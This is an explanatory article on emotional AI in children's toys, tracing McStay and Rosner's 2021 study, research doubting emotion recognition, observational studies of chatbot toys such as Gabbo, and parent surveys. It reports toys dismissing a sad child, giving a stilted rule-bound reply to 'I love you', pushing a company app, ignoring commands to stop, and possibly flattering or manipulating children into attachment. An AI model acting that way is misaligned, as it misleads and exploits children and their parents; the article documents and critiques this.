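# Andrew McStay and Gilad Rosner on emotional AI in children's toys and devices

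## What an emotion-sensing toy is, and how McStay and Rosner studied it

Emotional AI is technology that uses sensors and machine learning to try to sense, learn about and interact with human emotion. It grew out of affective computing, a branch of computer science that began in the 1990s and builds machines that register or respond to people's feelings. The data can come from a person's words, tone of voice, facial expression, gaze or gestures, or from bodily readings such as heart rate, breathing, temperature and the electrical properties of the skin. Any of these becomes emotion data when someone uses it to infer how a person feels.

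In March 2021 Andrew McStay and Gilad Rosner, two researchers based in Britain, published a study of this technology in products for children. McStay is Professor of Technology and Society at Bangor University in Wales and directs the Emotional AI Lab. Rosner works at the Internet of Things Privacy Forum, an organisation concerned with privacy in everyday objects that connect to the internet. In *Emotional artificial intelligence in children's toys and devices*, McStay and Rosner (2021) asked whether toys and wearables that sense children's emotions are acceptable and, if so, on what terms. They call a toy that uses emotional AI an "emotoy". They are interested in ethics, governance and what parents think, and do not claim expertise in the psychology of child development.

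### How such a toy works

A toy with a camera captures the child's face, and its software measures features such as the positions of the eyebrows and the corners of the mouth. A toy with a microphone would measure features such as pitch, loudness and speed of speech, and one with a pulse sensor would measure changes in heart rate. The software passes these measurements to a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, and the classifier returns a label such as "happy" or "angry".

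To train the classifier, developers gather a large set of photographs or recordings, and someone labels each one with an emotion. Training adjusts the classifier until its output mostly matches those labels. Given a new face, the classifier returns the label whose examples the face most resembles, often with a score for how close the match is. It has access only to outward signs, not to the feeling itself, and it cannot return an emotion that its developers left off the list. How often the label is right is much disputed.

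The product then uses the label. A toy might tell a joke to a child labelled sad, while a wearable might send the label to a parent's phone. In their survey, McStay and Rosner described a wristwatch that would tell parents whether a child was happy, stressed, angry or sad and keep a longer-term record. Such a watch was plausible in 2021. McStay and Rosner mention Moxo, a child's wearable from the start-up mPath, and note that Amazon's Halo and Garmin's devices already tracked emotion.

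McStay and Rosner's main example is Cozmo, a small robot that the company Anki released in 2016. It looked like a toy forklift truck with a screen for a face. They say Cozmo used its camera to recognise people and learn their names, and also sorted their expressions into six basic emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. It followed the sequence described above, in which the camera supplied an image, the classifier assigned one of the six labels and the robot's program chose a reaction.

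Cozmo also displayed moods of its own. It showed elation after winning a game, its mood fell if nobody "fed" it, and it might smash its forklift into the ground if it failed at a task. The Express Tribune's *New robot toy uses ‘emotions’ to interact with people* describes programmed feelings, such as happiness and anger, that competed for control of the robot's behaviour. The winning feeling appeared on the screen. Fortune (2016) reported that when Cozmo was happy, its two blue eyes could narrow into cartoonish slits. McStay and Rosner call this a synthetic personality, meaning a character that a machine presents and that behaves as if it had feelings or cared about the child.

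Cozmo, the best example of an emotoy in the 2021 article, acted out feelings when it was first released but took no account of children's. Hans Tappeiner, Anki's co-founder and president, told The Express Tribune that the vision system could already recognise happy, sad, angry and surprised faces, but added, "We don't use it yet". A year after the release, Anki opened the robot to simple programming, and children could then set it to recognise a smile, according to Popular Science's *Now kids can easily program a complex robot to recognize a smile*. The six-emotion description fits, at most, what Cozmo became later.

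Toys that appear to have feelings are much older than toys that detect them. In the 1920s a doll called Dolly Rekord recited nursery rhymes from a phonograph inside its body, and in 1959 Mattel's Chatty Cathy could speak 11 phrases, including "I love you". By the 1980s microprocessors had made possible Teddy Ruxpin, a bear that read stories aloud. Children had to imagine the feelings of all these toys. Drawing on Sherry Turkle's research into people's attachments to machines, McStay and Rosner date the change to the 1990s, when Bandai's Tamagotchi (1996) and Tiger Electronics' Furby (1998) gave children a toy whose state they had to watch and whose needs they had to meet. The 2010s brought connected toys, which rely on the internet, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Mattel's Hello Barbie held spoken conversations, as did CogniToys' Dino (2015), which ran on IBM's Watson system. Emotion sensing was the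 next addition and a small technical step, since many of these toys already had a microphone or camera.

### The interviews and the survey

In 2021, McStay and Rosner described emotoys as still relatively rare. They asked experts what they expected of such toys and then asked parents how they felt about the idea. They didn't observe children playing with the toys or measure the toys' effects.

The first stage consisted of 13 interviews, held between August 2019 and May 2020 and averaging an hour each. The interviewees worked in the UK, the rest of Europe and the United States. Six were academics, most of them specialists in data protection law or children's rights. Three came from non-governmental organisations: the Future of Privacy Forum, the Family Online Safety Institute and the Campaign for Commercial Free Childhood. Another three worked in industry, and the last was Jenny Radesky, a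 paediatrician who studies children's use of digital media. All agreed to be named and spoke for themselves, not for their employers.

The gaps in this list affect how far the findings apply. The three industry interviewees were Ben Bland of Sensum and Jag Minhas of Sensing-Feeling, both emotion-analysis companies, and Pamela Pavliscak, a designer and consultant. None of them made toys, so when the interviewees talk about what toymakers would do with emotion data, they are predicting the conduct of an industry that had no representative in the study. The interviewees also included no children, although one of them, the legal researcher Valerie Verdoodt, argued that toy companies should listen to children while developing such products. McStay and Rosner write in their introduction that they interviewed data protection regulators, but their list of the 13 interviewees includes nobody from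 a regulator.

McStay and Rosner analysed the transcripts by hand. Each marked sentences and paragraphs that related to points they knew from earlier research or raised something they had not foreseen. They turned these marks into codes, grouped the codes into categories, and grouped the categories into broader themes. They report that they reached similar conclusions separately and then settled the final list by debate, but they give no figure for how closely their coding agreed. The four themes were generational unfairness (the injustice of adults and companies collecting data about children, who have little say in it and may bear the consequences later), the susceptibility of parents, guarded interest in the possible benefits, and the need for good governance.

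Two features of the method limit what can be concluded from the themes. McStay and Rosner tailored their questions to each interviewee's expertise, so the interviews can't be used to count how many of the 13 held a given view. They also say they expected their leading theme, generational unfairness. That is normal when researchers know their field well and doesn't make the finding wrong, but it means the interviews are more useful for illustrating and extending an existing worry than for identifying a new one.

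In the second stage, the polling company ICM Unlimited surveyed a demographically representative sample of 1,000 UK parents online in February 2020, with breakdowns by region, work status, the parent's age and gender, and the children's ages. McStay and Rosner present the survey as a follow-up to themes established in the interviews, but by their dates the interviews continued for three months after the survey. The overlap was probably slight, because only one of the interviews they give a year for took place in 2020, the one with the children's digital rights researcher Sonia Livingstone.

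The published results cover five questions:

- how comfortable parents were with internet-connected toys that process data about a child's emotions;
- how comfortable they would be giving a child the emotion-reporting wristwatch;
- whether they agreed with five statements about such a wearable, for example that it would help with parenting or that it was intrusive;
- whether toy companies should have a duty to alert the authorities if emotion data suggested abuse, self-harm or severe distress;
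- how they would rank seven ways of telling parents what data a toy collects, from signs in the shop to notifications on a phone.

Much of the evidence on parents' hopes therefore concerns a watch rather than a toy. McStay and Rosner also did not describe the technology to parents at length or mention doubts about its accuracy, so parents were responding to the idea in principle. The two researchers say the survey asked about collecting children's emotion data for marketing, but their article does not report the answers.

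In August 2020, before the article, McStay and Rosner released a report for a wider readership, *Emotional AI and Children: Ethics, Parents, Governance*, funded by the HDI Network+ and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a UK public funder. In *New report time! ‘Emotional AI and Children’*, McStay lists among the report's sources expert interviews, UK surveys, and focus groups that the Institute of Imagination in London helped to run. The 2021 article does not include the focus groups, though McStay and Rosner write there that further qualitative work would help resolve an apparent paradox in the survey: many parents thought an emotion-reporting wearable would help them, yet many did not know what they would do with the information. In the report, they also predicted that toys would in time gain sensors for heart rate, blood flow and skin conductivity. McStay called the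 arrival of these toys "a matter of when rather than if" and expected emotion sensing to spread with little fanfare and no tipping point.

### From emotion sensors to conversation

Toys that respond to children's feelings did spread, but mostly through a different technology and with plenty of publicity. The toys now at issue are AI chatbot toys, which hold open-ended conversations using a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce replies in ordinary language. The model usually runs on a company's servers, so the toy needs the internet. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media for families, assessed the risks of three AI chatbot toys in *AI Toys* (2026). The three, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, were popular at the start of that year.

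Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, say these products share open-ended spoken dialogue, memory from one conversation to the next, and personalised responses. They class Hello Barbie, which could also talk, with earlier toys that relied on constrained AI built for specific tasks. In a chatbot toy, software turns the child's speech into text, a language model composes a reply, and a synthetic voice speaks it. This process requires neither a pre-written reply nor an emotion label.

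The toy can still respond to feelings. UNB's *Researchers warn AI toys for toddlers may misread emotions, call for regulation* reports that Gabbo, a soft toy from the company Curio, contains a voice-activated chatbot from OpenAI. It also reports that when a three-year-old told Gabbo "I'm sad", the toy answered, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot. Let's keep the fun going." The model was responding to the child's words. The exchange comes from a year-long project that the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes as the first systematic study of how such toys may influence development up to the age of five.

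Gabbo is an emotoy if the term covers any toy that tries to sense and interact with a child's emotional life, but perhaps not if it requires a separate classifier that reads faces or voices. McStay and Rosner's definition supports the wider reading because it isn't limited to any technique, and they put words first in their list of the data that emotional AI uses. A toy that invites a child to talk about feelings, answers in kind and remembers the conversation easily fits that definition. *The Machine-Readable Child* (Rosner and McStay, 2025), a study of Canadian privacy law, moves towards this reading by counting AI companions, along with toys, games and education, among the places where children now meet emotional AI. The wider reading is also more useful, since a stored transcript of what a child said when upset is emotion data even if no software labelled it "sad". Some of the 2020 survey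 still applies under this reading. Its first question, about internet-connected toys that process data about a child's emotions, covers a chatbot toy, though probably few of the parents who answered it pictured one.

Some manufacturers and sellers still explicitly advertise emotion sensing. The Shenzhen company Haivivi sells Coco-Mate toys in the character of the Japanese superhero Ultraman, and Xinhua's *AI breathes more emotional value into time-honored toy industry* (2026) describes them as able to "comprehend" users' emotions through voice dialogue. This description is closer to promotion than to a technical account, and it doesn't specify whether the toy has an emotion classifier or just a language model. It is similarly unclear whether toys with cameras sense emotion. *AI Toys Advisory* (2025), from Fairplay, an American group that campaigns against marketing to children, warns of voice,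 gesture and facial recognition software in AI toys, but facial recognition software can identify a person without judging their expression.

These toys are no longer rare. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), a coalition of more than 155 child safety groups and experts found over 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site in November 2026, priced from $29 to $499, and some sellers promised that a toy would track a child's emotional growth. The coalition asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales. On 3 December, Ulanoff (2026) reported in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* that Amazon had begun removing many of them and would put strict controls on those it sells in future.

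## Judging the risks to the child

In 2021, McStay and Rosner doubted that such toys could tell what a child feels, which anyone deciding whether to buy, sell or approve one might ask first. Interviewees with and without technical training saw problems in the methods behind emotion sensing. McStay and Rosner themselves objected to the industry's heavy reliance on a list of six basic emotions that goes back to a 1971 paper by the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen.

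### Can the toy tell what a child feels?

The main evidence on faces is a long review of the research, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), which examined the reliability and specificity of each supposed expression. Reliability is how consistently people make the face when they have the feeling, and specificity is how rarely they make it when they don't. A toy needs both to infer anger from a scowl. The review found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not consistently, and that a scowl often has nothing to do with emotion.

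Suppose a child is angry in 10 out of 100 moments and scowls in 3 of those 10. In the other 90 moments the child is concentrating, tired or squinting at the sun, and scowls in 9 of them. A toy that treats every scowl as anger will report anger 12 times and be right 3 times. It will also miss 7 of the 10 angry moments. A sharper camera wouldn't help, because the toy already detects every scowl correctly.

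Studies of babies show the same problem. In one experiment described in the review, researchers restrained the arms of one-year-olds, expecting to make them angry. The babies made the supposed anger face only 24 per cent of the time, while 54 per cent of them made the face for surprise. In another, 11-month-olds made the same facial movements when a toy gorilla head growled at them as when someone held their arms, although observers judged them fearful or angry from their body movements.

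McStay and Rosner cite the review as evidence that reading faces works especially badly with children, whose expressions are still developing. Barrett and colleagues themselves write only that the findings for infants and children "parallel" those for adults, in whom a face is also a poor guide to a feeling. Babies are also too young for most of these toys. The review therefore gives good reason to distrust any toy that reads faces, but not to think that the problem is peculiar to children.

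McStay and Rosner's other point from the review, that such systems lack context, is stronger. A camera pointed at a child's face can't show why the child is frowning. A chatbot toy can get the reason from what the child says, such as "my brother broke my tower," but only if it recognizes the words correctly.

McStay and Rosner also rely on a machine-learning experiment. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* (Azari, Westlin and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of getting a computer to sort data. In supervised learning, the program is trained on labelled examples, as a toy's emotion classifier is. In unsupervised learning, the program gets no labels and groups whatever looks alike. For example, a program trained on buttons labelled "coat" and "shirt" may learn to tell the two apart fairly well. Without the labels, it might sort the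 same buttons by colour, and each group would then contain both coat and shirt buttons.

The results for emotions were similar. In the first of three sets of data, 16 people lay in a brain scanner and listened to scenes meant to make them feel happy, sad or afraid. The supervised program, which was trained with the emotion labels, picked the intended emotion 46 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for guessing. The unsupervised program, which had no labels, found one group in the scans of eight people, two groups in six and three groups in only two, and its groups mixed the emotions together. With heart signals from 46 people in daily life and with ratings of video clips, the supervised program again did better than chance, and the unsupervised program's groups again did not match the labels.

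McStay and Rosner conclude from this that emotion labels impose a viewpoint, so that a system may find what its designers set it up to find. That may be right, but Azari and colleagues offered two explanations and said they could not tell from their results which was correct. Emotion categories might be less uniform than the labels imply, with one person's fear differing greatly from another's. Or the categories might be real, but obscured by other signals in the data. McStay and Rosner report only the first explanation and present it as the conclusion. The experiment also used no faces or voices, and it isn't wholly independent of the review, because the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett worked on both. The experiment's heart-signal result is probably the most practical for a wearable. Even when the program had trained on a person's own data and only had to choose among that person's three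 most frequent emotion words, it was right 47 per cent of the time.

Combining several signals could make emotional AI more accurate, but McStay and Rosner point out that it also widens surveillance. A toy that checks a child's face against voice and pulse, for example, collects three kinds of intimate data instead of one. Jag Minhas, of the emotion-analysis company Sensing-Feeling, expected high confidence to come from systems that combine signals, partly because the data then available for training were still at an early, academic stage. He said his own company would probably avoid building its technology into objects meant mainly for children.

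### What could go wrong if it can

Solving the accuracy problem would not remove McStay and Rosner's main worry, generational unfairness, and might make it worse, since accurate data are more useful to a company. The idea has roots in the habit of posting children's photographs online without their consent. Josh Golin, of the Campaign for Commercial Free Childhood, thought emotion sensing went further, because children would lose the choice of when to share a feeling, even while playing in their own bedrooms. Stephen Balkam, of the Family Online Safety Institute, feared that the tracking would continue into adulthood and that universities, health services and employers would obtain the results.

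McStay and Rosner divide the unfairness into three parts: manipulation, lasting records and synthetic personalities.

Manipulation becomes possible when a company understands a child's feelings better than the child does. Jenny Radesky, the paediatrician among the interviewees, said that children have limited awareness of their own emotions, let alone of data collection or machine learning. A company could take advantage of this by choosing the moment when a child is most likely to want something. Ben Bland, of the emotion-analysis company Sensum, expected data on negative feelings to be worth the most, because "people spend more when depressed". Amelia Vance, of the Future of Privacy Forum, thought that some nudging of children could be good, but that technologies which influence emotions "are pushing past nudging to outright manipulation". All this was a forecast, though McStay and Rosner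 add that social media companies have long profited from profiling children's emotions. They give no case of a toy company doing so.

The worry about lasting records starts from children's tendency to confide in things that talk. Golin gave the example of Hello Barbie, saying that Mattel employees were going to listen to children's conversations with the doll and that the company was going to share them with third parties it had not clearly identified. He could see the use of a device that suggested how to calm a child down, but he objected to keeping the suggestion in a profile, where the child might be labelled "prone to tantrums". Radesky's objection was about development. Children work out who they are partly by leaving earlier versions of themselves behind, and she thought that only the child, the family and others who could make real meaning of those years should remember them. McStay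 and Rosner cite research in which young children attributed human-like qualities to Amazon's Alexa, which gives some support to the idea that children confide in talking devices. The claim that an old record would later harm someone is a prediction.

The third part concerns synthetic personalities. Radesky described young children as "magical thinkers" who readily accept appearances, and so may believe that a toy that acts hurt is hurt and that they ought to treat it morally. McStay and Rosner connect this with an argument by the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who objects that simulated empathy is deceptive, because the machine mimics a feeling it doesn't have, and that it creates an unequal relationship, because only the child cares. A manufacturer could exploit that care, for example by having the toy express sadness when the child wants to stop playing. Pasquale's first objection would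 hold even if no manufacturer did this. It depends on whether children are deceived, which researchers can at least partly check, whereas the second danger depends on a forecast.

Minhas also suggested that a small child might learn from an emotion-sensing device what feelings there are to have. Unlike an adult, a small child cannot refuse the device, switch the function off or dispute its short list of emotions. Minhas thought this might "breed a generation of people who have a very confined set of personalities". This is the most speculative of the interviewees' worries, and testing it would take years. It also applies more to a classifier with six labels than to a chatbot toy, whose language model has a large vocabulary for feelings. A chatbot toy might still narrow a child's emotional range by responding to every feeling with the same cheerfulness.

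### What the child might gain

None of the 13 interviewees supported emotoys without reservation, but several could imagine good uses, which McStay and Rosner call "guarded interest". Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's digital rights, said she partly shared the public's wish to say "Stop!" But she also expected decent organisations to make well-meaning proposals, and thought healthcare had the best case. She saw the debate as being about trade-offs, particularly whose data a product collects and who benefits. Eva Lievens, a specialist in children's rights, suggested that a toy might comfort a very sick child who was lonely in hospital. Vance, who had described tests of the talking dinosaur Dino, thought such toys might help a primary school pupil who struggles to manage strong feelings and calm down.

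In a hospital or classroom, unlike in a bedroom, there is a specific need and a trained adult nearby who can notice the toy's mistakes. An argument for emotoys in a children's ward therefore doesn't apply to toys for general sale. These benefits, like the harms, are forecasts, and McStay and Rosner report no measurements from the tests of Dino.

Pamela Pavliscak, a designer and consultant, doubted that children would want emotoys. She thought adult toymakers misunderstood play. Children are unlikely to ask Barbie for advice on clothes, she said, and much more likely to cut off her hair. She could think of hardly any electronic toy from the previous 30 years that had held children's interest. Golin was a little more hopeful and thought a smart toy could be good for children if it let them use their own creativity. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) takes up that idea with ToyTalk, a research prototype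 that lets young children decide what character an AI toy should have. Their choices only partly determine how the toy behaves, because the language model still generates what it says, so the children have to make sense of a character that may not act as they intended.

### What researchers saw when children played

In 2021 there was little evidence to test these forecasts against, and there still isn't much for the youngest children. A University of Cambridge team found only seven relevant studies worldwide, according to The Morning's *AI toys for young children need tighter rules, researchers warn* (2026). The team's own report, by Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson, appeared in March 2026.

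Goodacre and Gibson surveyed early-years educators and held focus groups and workshops with practitioners and 19 leaders of children's charities. They also filmed 14 children, aged three to five, playing with the soft toy Gabbo at children's centres in London, then interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to support the conversation. The University of Cambridge says the study was kept small so that the researchers could watch play in detail, and that it focused on areas with high levels of disadvantage. A study of 14 children and one toy can show that certain things happen, but not how common they are or how they affect a child over time.

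Children hugged and kissed Gabbo and said they loved it. When one five-year-old said "I love you", the toy answered, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided", and asked how the child would like to proceed. Gibson told Dezeen's *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns* that the reply was perhaps "overcompensation" in the toy's safety rules. She didn't want the toy to say it loved the child back. She suggested that it call the remark sweet, explain that it is "just a toy and a bot" without feelings like the child's, and offer a hug. She wanted to try this reply with families first.

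Dezeen reports that when the three-year-old said "I'm sad", Gabbo misheard it as "you're sad", to which "I'm a happy little bot" was a reasonable reply. This error differs from those that Barrett and Azari studied, because the toy failed to recognise the speech before it could infer any feeling from the words. The effect on the child may have been much the same, and the researchers note that the reply may have signalled that the sadness was unimportant.

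Other failures concerned play. Gabbo sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's and kept talking when interrupted. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said it couldn't open it and changed the subject. Pretend play and play with other people are important at this age, so these failures matter even when no strong feeling is involved. They also support Pavliscak's suspicion that toymakers misunderstand play, although some look like technical faults that better software could fix.

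The benefits in the report are mostly hopes. Most of the parents and educators felt that AI toys could help children's communication skills, and one parent said, "If it's sold, I want to buy it," but Goodacre and Gibson did not measure whether any child's language improved. Their main worry, that children may take their feelings to the toy instead of to an adult and get comfort from neither, is also partly a forecast. Goodacre cautioned that the hugs and declarations of love might simply reflect vivid imaginations, as they would with an ordinary teddy bear. The observations therefore support Radesky's point about how readily young children show affection to a talking toy, but they don't show that the children were deceived about what it was.

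Older children were less forgiving. In October 2025 Dangol and colleagues, at the University of Washington, watched eight children aged 6 to 11 play with Gabbo and two other Curio toys, Grem and Grok. At first the children asked the toys their names, birthdays and favourite numbers, and one hugged a toy when it said its favourite number was seven. As the toys kept misunderstanding them, some children became hostile, calling the toys ugly and evil and joking about throwing one into the ocean. The toys stayed friendly and often apologised. The researchers worry that children learn nothing about the effect of unkindness from a companion that never objects. Radesky has almost the opposite concern, about children who feel morally obliged to a machine.

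This study also provides some evidence on manipulation and record-keeping. The toys stopped when told "go to sleep" but not "go to bed", and one boy complained that his "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". They also steered children towards the company's phone app, which two boys described as "advertising". None of this shows a toy using a child's mood to sell something, and the failure to stop may have been due to poor design. The evidence on record-keeping is more direct, because the researchers obtained written logs of the children's conversations from the same app.

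The children also completed comic strips about situations the researchers had invented. In one, a toy revealed a secret a child had told it. One boy drew himself throwing the toy in the bin, while a girl thought it should apologise and decided to tell it no more secrets. In another, a toy forgot a child's friends and asked for $4.99 for a longer memory. The girl who completed it accepted the toy's excuse and, although she had noticed the sales pitch, began to haggle over the price as though the toy had set it. The study is a weak basis for generalising because it involved eight children who already knew the researchers and played with adults present. Aayushi Dangol nevertheless told UW News, in *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026), that parents should know that the toys may give wrong answers, flatter children excessively or manipulate them into attachment.

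Much larger samples are available only for teenagers, and for software rather than toys. For *Do AI Companions Understand?*, McStay and Bakir (2026) surveyed 1,009 UK users of AI companions aged 13 to 18 between 7 and 17 November 2025, and they published the results in January. They defined companions broadly, including general chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions*, 56 per cent believed that these systems can think or understand, but 77 per cent said that they cannot feel. Fifty-three per cent had moderate to complete trust in the information and advice they received.

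The answers are fairly reassuring about Minhas's fear of a "shift away from the human touch". Two thirds of these teenagers said AI companions had no effect on their friendships, 26 per cent said the systems helped them make more friends, and 7 per cent said they were replacing some friendships. But these are users' own judgements, and teenagers, unlike three-year-olds, have usually formed friendships before they first use a chatbot.

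Although 44 per cent said they would always prefer a human to an AI for serious matters, 52 per cent had at some point confided in an AI companion about something important or serious. Since 77 per cent denied that the systems can feel, many of those who confided must have done so without believing that the AI felt anything for them. If a toy replies honestly that it has no feelings like the child's, as Gibson proposed, this may therefore reduce deception without reducing how much the child discloses.

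## Judging what parents want and where they are vulnerable

Young children can't weigh these risks, so their parents have to. McStay and Rosner argue that parents are often badly placed to do this and need protection too.

### Why parents may need protection

Sonia Livingstone, the children's digital rights researcher, thought that parents understand little about personal data. Once they start to think about who has their child's data, she said, they get quite anxious. She also warned that if a wearable tracked a child's stress, "the parent might misunderstand and get it wrong", for example by mistaking a pulse raised by running for a sign of fear.

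Parents are only partly to blame for their poor understanding. While choosing a toy for its study, the University of Cambridge team found that many toys' privacy practices were unclear or lacked important details. Even among the early-years practitioners it surveyed, nearly half didn't know where to find reliable information on AI safety for young children.

Better information may not help a parent who is too tired to use it. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician, said that adults are still developing when they have a baby, and that a child who won't sleep or calm down leaves them in no state to make careful decisions about privacy. McStay and Rosner add that even well-informed people tend to give up long-term privacy for a short-term benefit. A device that calms a crying child helps tonight, but any harm from the data it stores may come years later. The designer Pamela Pavliscak accused the whole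 tech industry of "preying on the vulnerability of parents as well as children", but admitted "I would totally go for that" when she remembered how tired she had been as a parent.

Radesky expected companies to market emotion sensing to parents first, perhaps by promising to predict and stop tantrums. The baby-monitor company Nanit shows how such a business can grow. *Spyware for Babies* (Schneier, 2026) describes the company's plans to use its camera to track speech, language and motor skills, and to stay in children's bedrooms into early adolescence. None of this is emotion sensing, but a company with a camera already in the bedroom could easily add it.

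Some parents may buy such a device because they are afraid of failing. McStay and Rosner take this point from the internet researcher Tama Leaver, who argues that apps and cot sensors have made close surveillance a normal part of childcare, so a parent who doesn't use them may seem neglectful. Michoud, Locke and del Río Carral (2025), in *Mothers discourses on baby monitors*, found a similar attitude in 43 posts on Mumsnet, a British website for parents. One mother wrote that her three-month-old's sensor pad went off several times a night, though the baby was always breathing normally. She half wished she had never bought it, but didn't dare stop using it in case the baby really did stop breathing.

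The posts can't show how common this is, since parents who are happy with their monitors have less reason to write. The fear of a baby's death is also much stronger than any fear a mood tracker is likely to address. But milder self-doubt is widespread. In Pew Research Center's *How Parents Manage Screen Time for Kids* (2025), a survey of 3,054 US parents of children aged 12 and under, 42 per cent said they could do better at managing screens.

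Pavliscak saw some good in baby monitors that detect emotion, but she also feared that parents would no longer learn to tell "an angry cry and fussy cry" apart. Lockhart-Bouron, Anikin and colleagues (2023), in *Infant cries convey both stable and dynamic information about age and identity*, tested a related skill, telling why a baby is crying. They recorded 24 babies at home in France and classified 39,201 cries as due to hunger, discomfort or isolation, mainly according to what stopped the crying. A machine-learning program identified the cause 36 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by guessing. Adults who had practised on one baby's cries managed about 35 per cent, and parents did no better than anyone else.

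Those adults heard short recordings of a baby who wasn't their own. At home, the parents' explanation matched the remedy that worked 75 per cent of the time, though they recorded both on the same form, so hindsight may have raised the figure. Presumably they knew things the recordings left out, such as when the baby had last eaten. If so, the skill at risk is mostly paying attention to the baby's day, and a device that analyses only the cry can't replace it. People can hear how distressed a baby is more reliably than they can hear why, and the ability to hear distress may be closer to what Pavliscak meant. The experiment didn't test whether relying on a device weakens either ability.

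Some parents want such a device anyway. Nursery Today reports that in a YouGov survey for Kind + Jugend, a trade fair for baby products, parents repeatedly asked for applications that could analyse a baby's cues or crying.

### What parents said in 2020

The table shows how the 1,000 UK parents answered questions about toys, the wearable and the duty to report. It combines the stronger and weaker forms of each answer and leaves out "don't know" answers.

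| Subject | Comfortable or agree | Neither | Uncomfortable or disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected toys that process data about a child's emotions | 30% | 20% | 48% |
| A wearable that reports a child's emotions to the parent | 43% | 18% | 37% |
| The wearable would help my parenting | 43% | 27% | 29% |
| It would strengthen my bond with my children | 43% | 26% | 30% |
| It is intrusive | 59% | 26% | 14% |
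| I don't know what I'd do with the information | 42% | 30% | 26% |
| I'd be concerned about who has access to the data | 80% | 11% | 8% |
| Toy companies have a duty to report suspected abuse, self-harm or severe distress | 54% | 21% | 16% |

Parents were noticeably more comfortable with the wearable than with the toys. McStay and Rosner suggest this is because parents were already familiar with personal devices that measure the body. Parents may instead have cared about who would receive the data. The question about the wearable specified that the parent would get the readings, while the question about toys specified no recipient. Parents were also highly concerned about access to the data, which fits this explanation. But the two questions differed in both the device and the recipient, so the survey can't show which explanation is right.

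McStay and Rosner describe parents' answers as ambivalent and attribute this to parents wanting to do the right thing. Parenting already involves watching over a child, so parents may accept some intrusion as part of doing it well and still worry about who else sees the data. Some parents expected the wearable to help but didn't know what to do with its information. To explain this apparent paradox, McStay and Rosner suggest that parents are used to digital media in family life but not to emotion sensing, and might just like a general sense of how their child is doing.

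This explanation works only if the same parents gave both answers. The published totals give only the minimum overlap. Eighty per cent were concerned about access and 43 per cent expected help with parenting, which adds up to 123 per cent, so at least 23 per cent of parents must have said both. That is more than half of those who expected help, so the ambivalence about privacy is real. But the 43 per cent who expected help and the 42 per cent who wouldn't know what to do with the information add up to only 85 per cent. These could be entirely different parents, and the apparent paradox could just be disagreement between them.

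The survey also had no questions about guilt. McStay and Rosner accept that they can't tell from it why parents were interested in wearables, yet in the same discussion they advise regulators to treat sales tactics based on guilt and failure as a problem. The advice is sensible, but its support comes from Leaver and Radesky, and now from the Mumsnet posts, not from the survey of 1,000 parents.

A more serious limit, which McStay and Rosner acknowledge, is that the survey did not mention the doubts about accuracy. A parent who assumes that a watch can tell stress from excitement is judging a better product than the research supports. The share of parents who expected help, 43 per cent, might well have been lower if they had known about these doubts. The researchers also had little control over whether people answering online were paying attention, although people may have answered more frankly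 without an interviewer.

Sampling error matters for the closer results. A perfectly random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way, and a weighted online panel is unlikely to do better. The margin on the gap between two answers is wider, about 5.5 points for the question on the wearable. Comfortable parents outnumbered uncomfortable ones by 6 points on that question, which is only just distinguishable from an even split. The 18-point gap in the other direction for toys is much more secure.

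### What parents say now that the toys are on sale

By late 2025, parents could judge AI toys that were already in the shops. Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026) presents a poll of 1,004 US parents of children aged eight and under, which the research company SSRS conducted in the first week of December 2025. CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026) reports that 49 per cent of the parents had bought such a toy or were considering it, a figure that doesn't separate the two groups.

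US parents were about as likely to be concerned about data as UK parents had been five years earlier. Common Sense Media (2026) found that 83 per cent of the US parents were at least moderately concerned about toys collecting personal information, and 79 per cent were concerned about setting limits on a child's use. More than half did not want a toy to act as a friend or provide emotional comfort, though nearly one in five did. This is compatible with what parents hoped for in 2020, because they were considering a wearable that would help them understand their child, whereas a toy that comforts the child takes over part of the parent's role.

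Common Sense Media also paid for the poll, according to SSRS's *How parents view AI-enabled toys for young children*, and published it alongside its advice that no child of five or under should have an AI toy. This is a reason to look closely at how the questions were worded and which results the organisation chose to stress, though it doesn't invalidate the answers.

*Half of children have AI toys despite safety concerns* (2026) reports a newer survey of 1,000 UK parents of children up to 16. Its sponsor, BSI, has a different interest, since it is the national standards body and also sells product testing. Half of the parents said their child had been given an AI toy or learning device, a category that includes tablets and so overstates how common talking toys are. Three quarters worried that internet-connected AI toys would expose their child to unwanted content or data risks. At least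 a quarter of the parents must fall into both groups, so the "despite" in the title is fair for at least that many. Parents were about as likely to let a child play unsupervised with an AI toy (54 per cent) as outside on the street (51 per cent).

McStay and Rosner mention earlier research on women's desire to track their own bodies and their infants. But in the YouGov survey reported by Nursery Today, 59 per cent of fathers and only 41 per cent of mothers were open to AI in baby products. Parents under 25 were the most open, at 68 per cent. The article gives neither the sample size nor the country, so the survey raises doubt about who is most open to these products but doesn't settle the question.

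### Should a toy company report a child in danger?

A duty to report is appealing because a toy may be present when no helpful adult is. But the survey question assumed that the company would have good grounds for its suspicion. McStay and Rosner warn that emotion sensing could produce false alarms and miss real cases in the most sensitive circumstances.

False alarms could far outnumber correct ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 children have such a toy and that 1 per cent of them, or 100, are at risk. Suppose also that the detector is right 90 per cent of the time, both for children at risk and for the rest. It correctly flags 90 of the 100 and misses 10. Of the other 9,900 children, it wrongly flags 10 per cent, or 990. The company now has 1,080 alarms, and eleven of every twelve concern a child who is not at risk.

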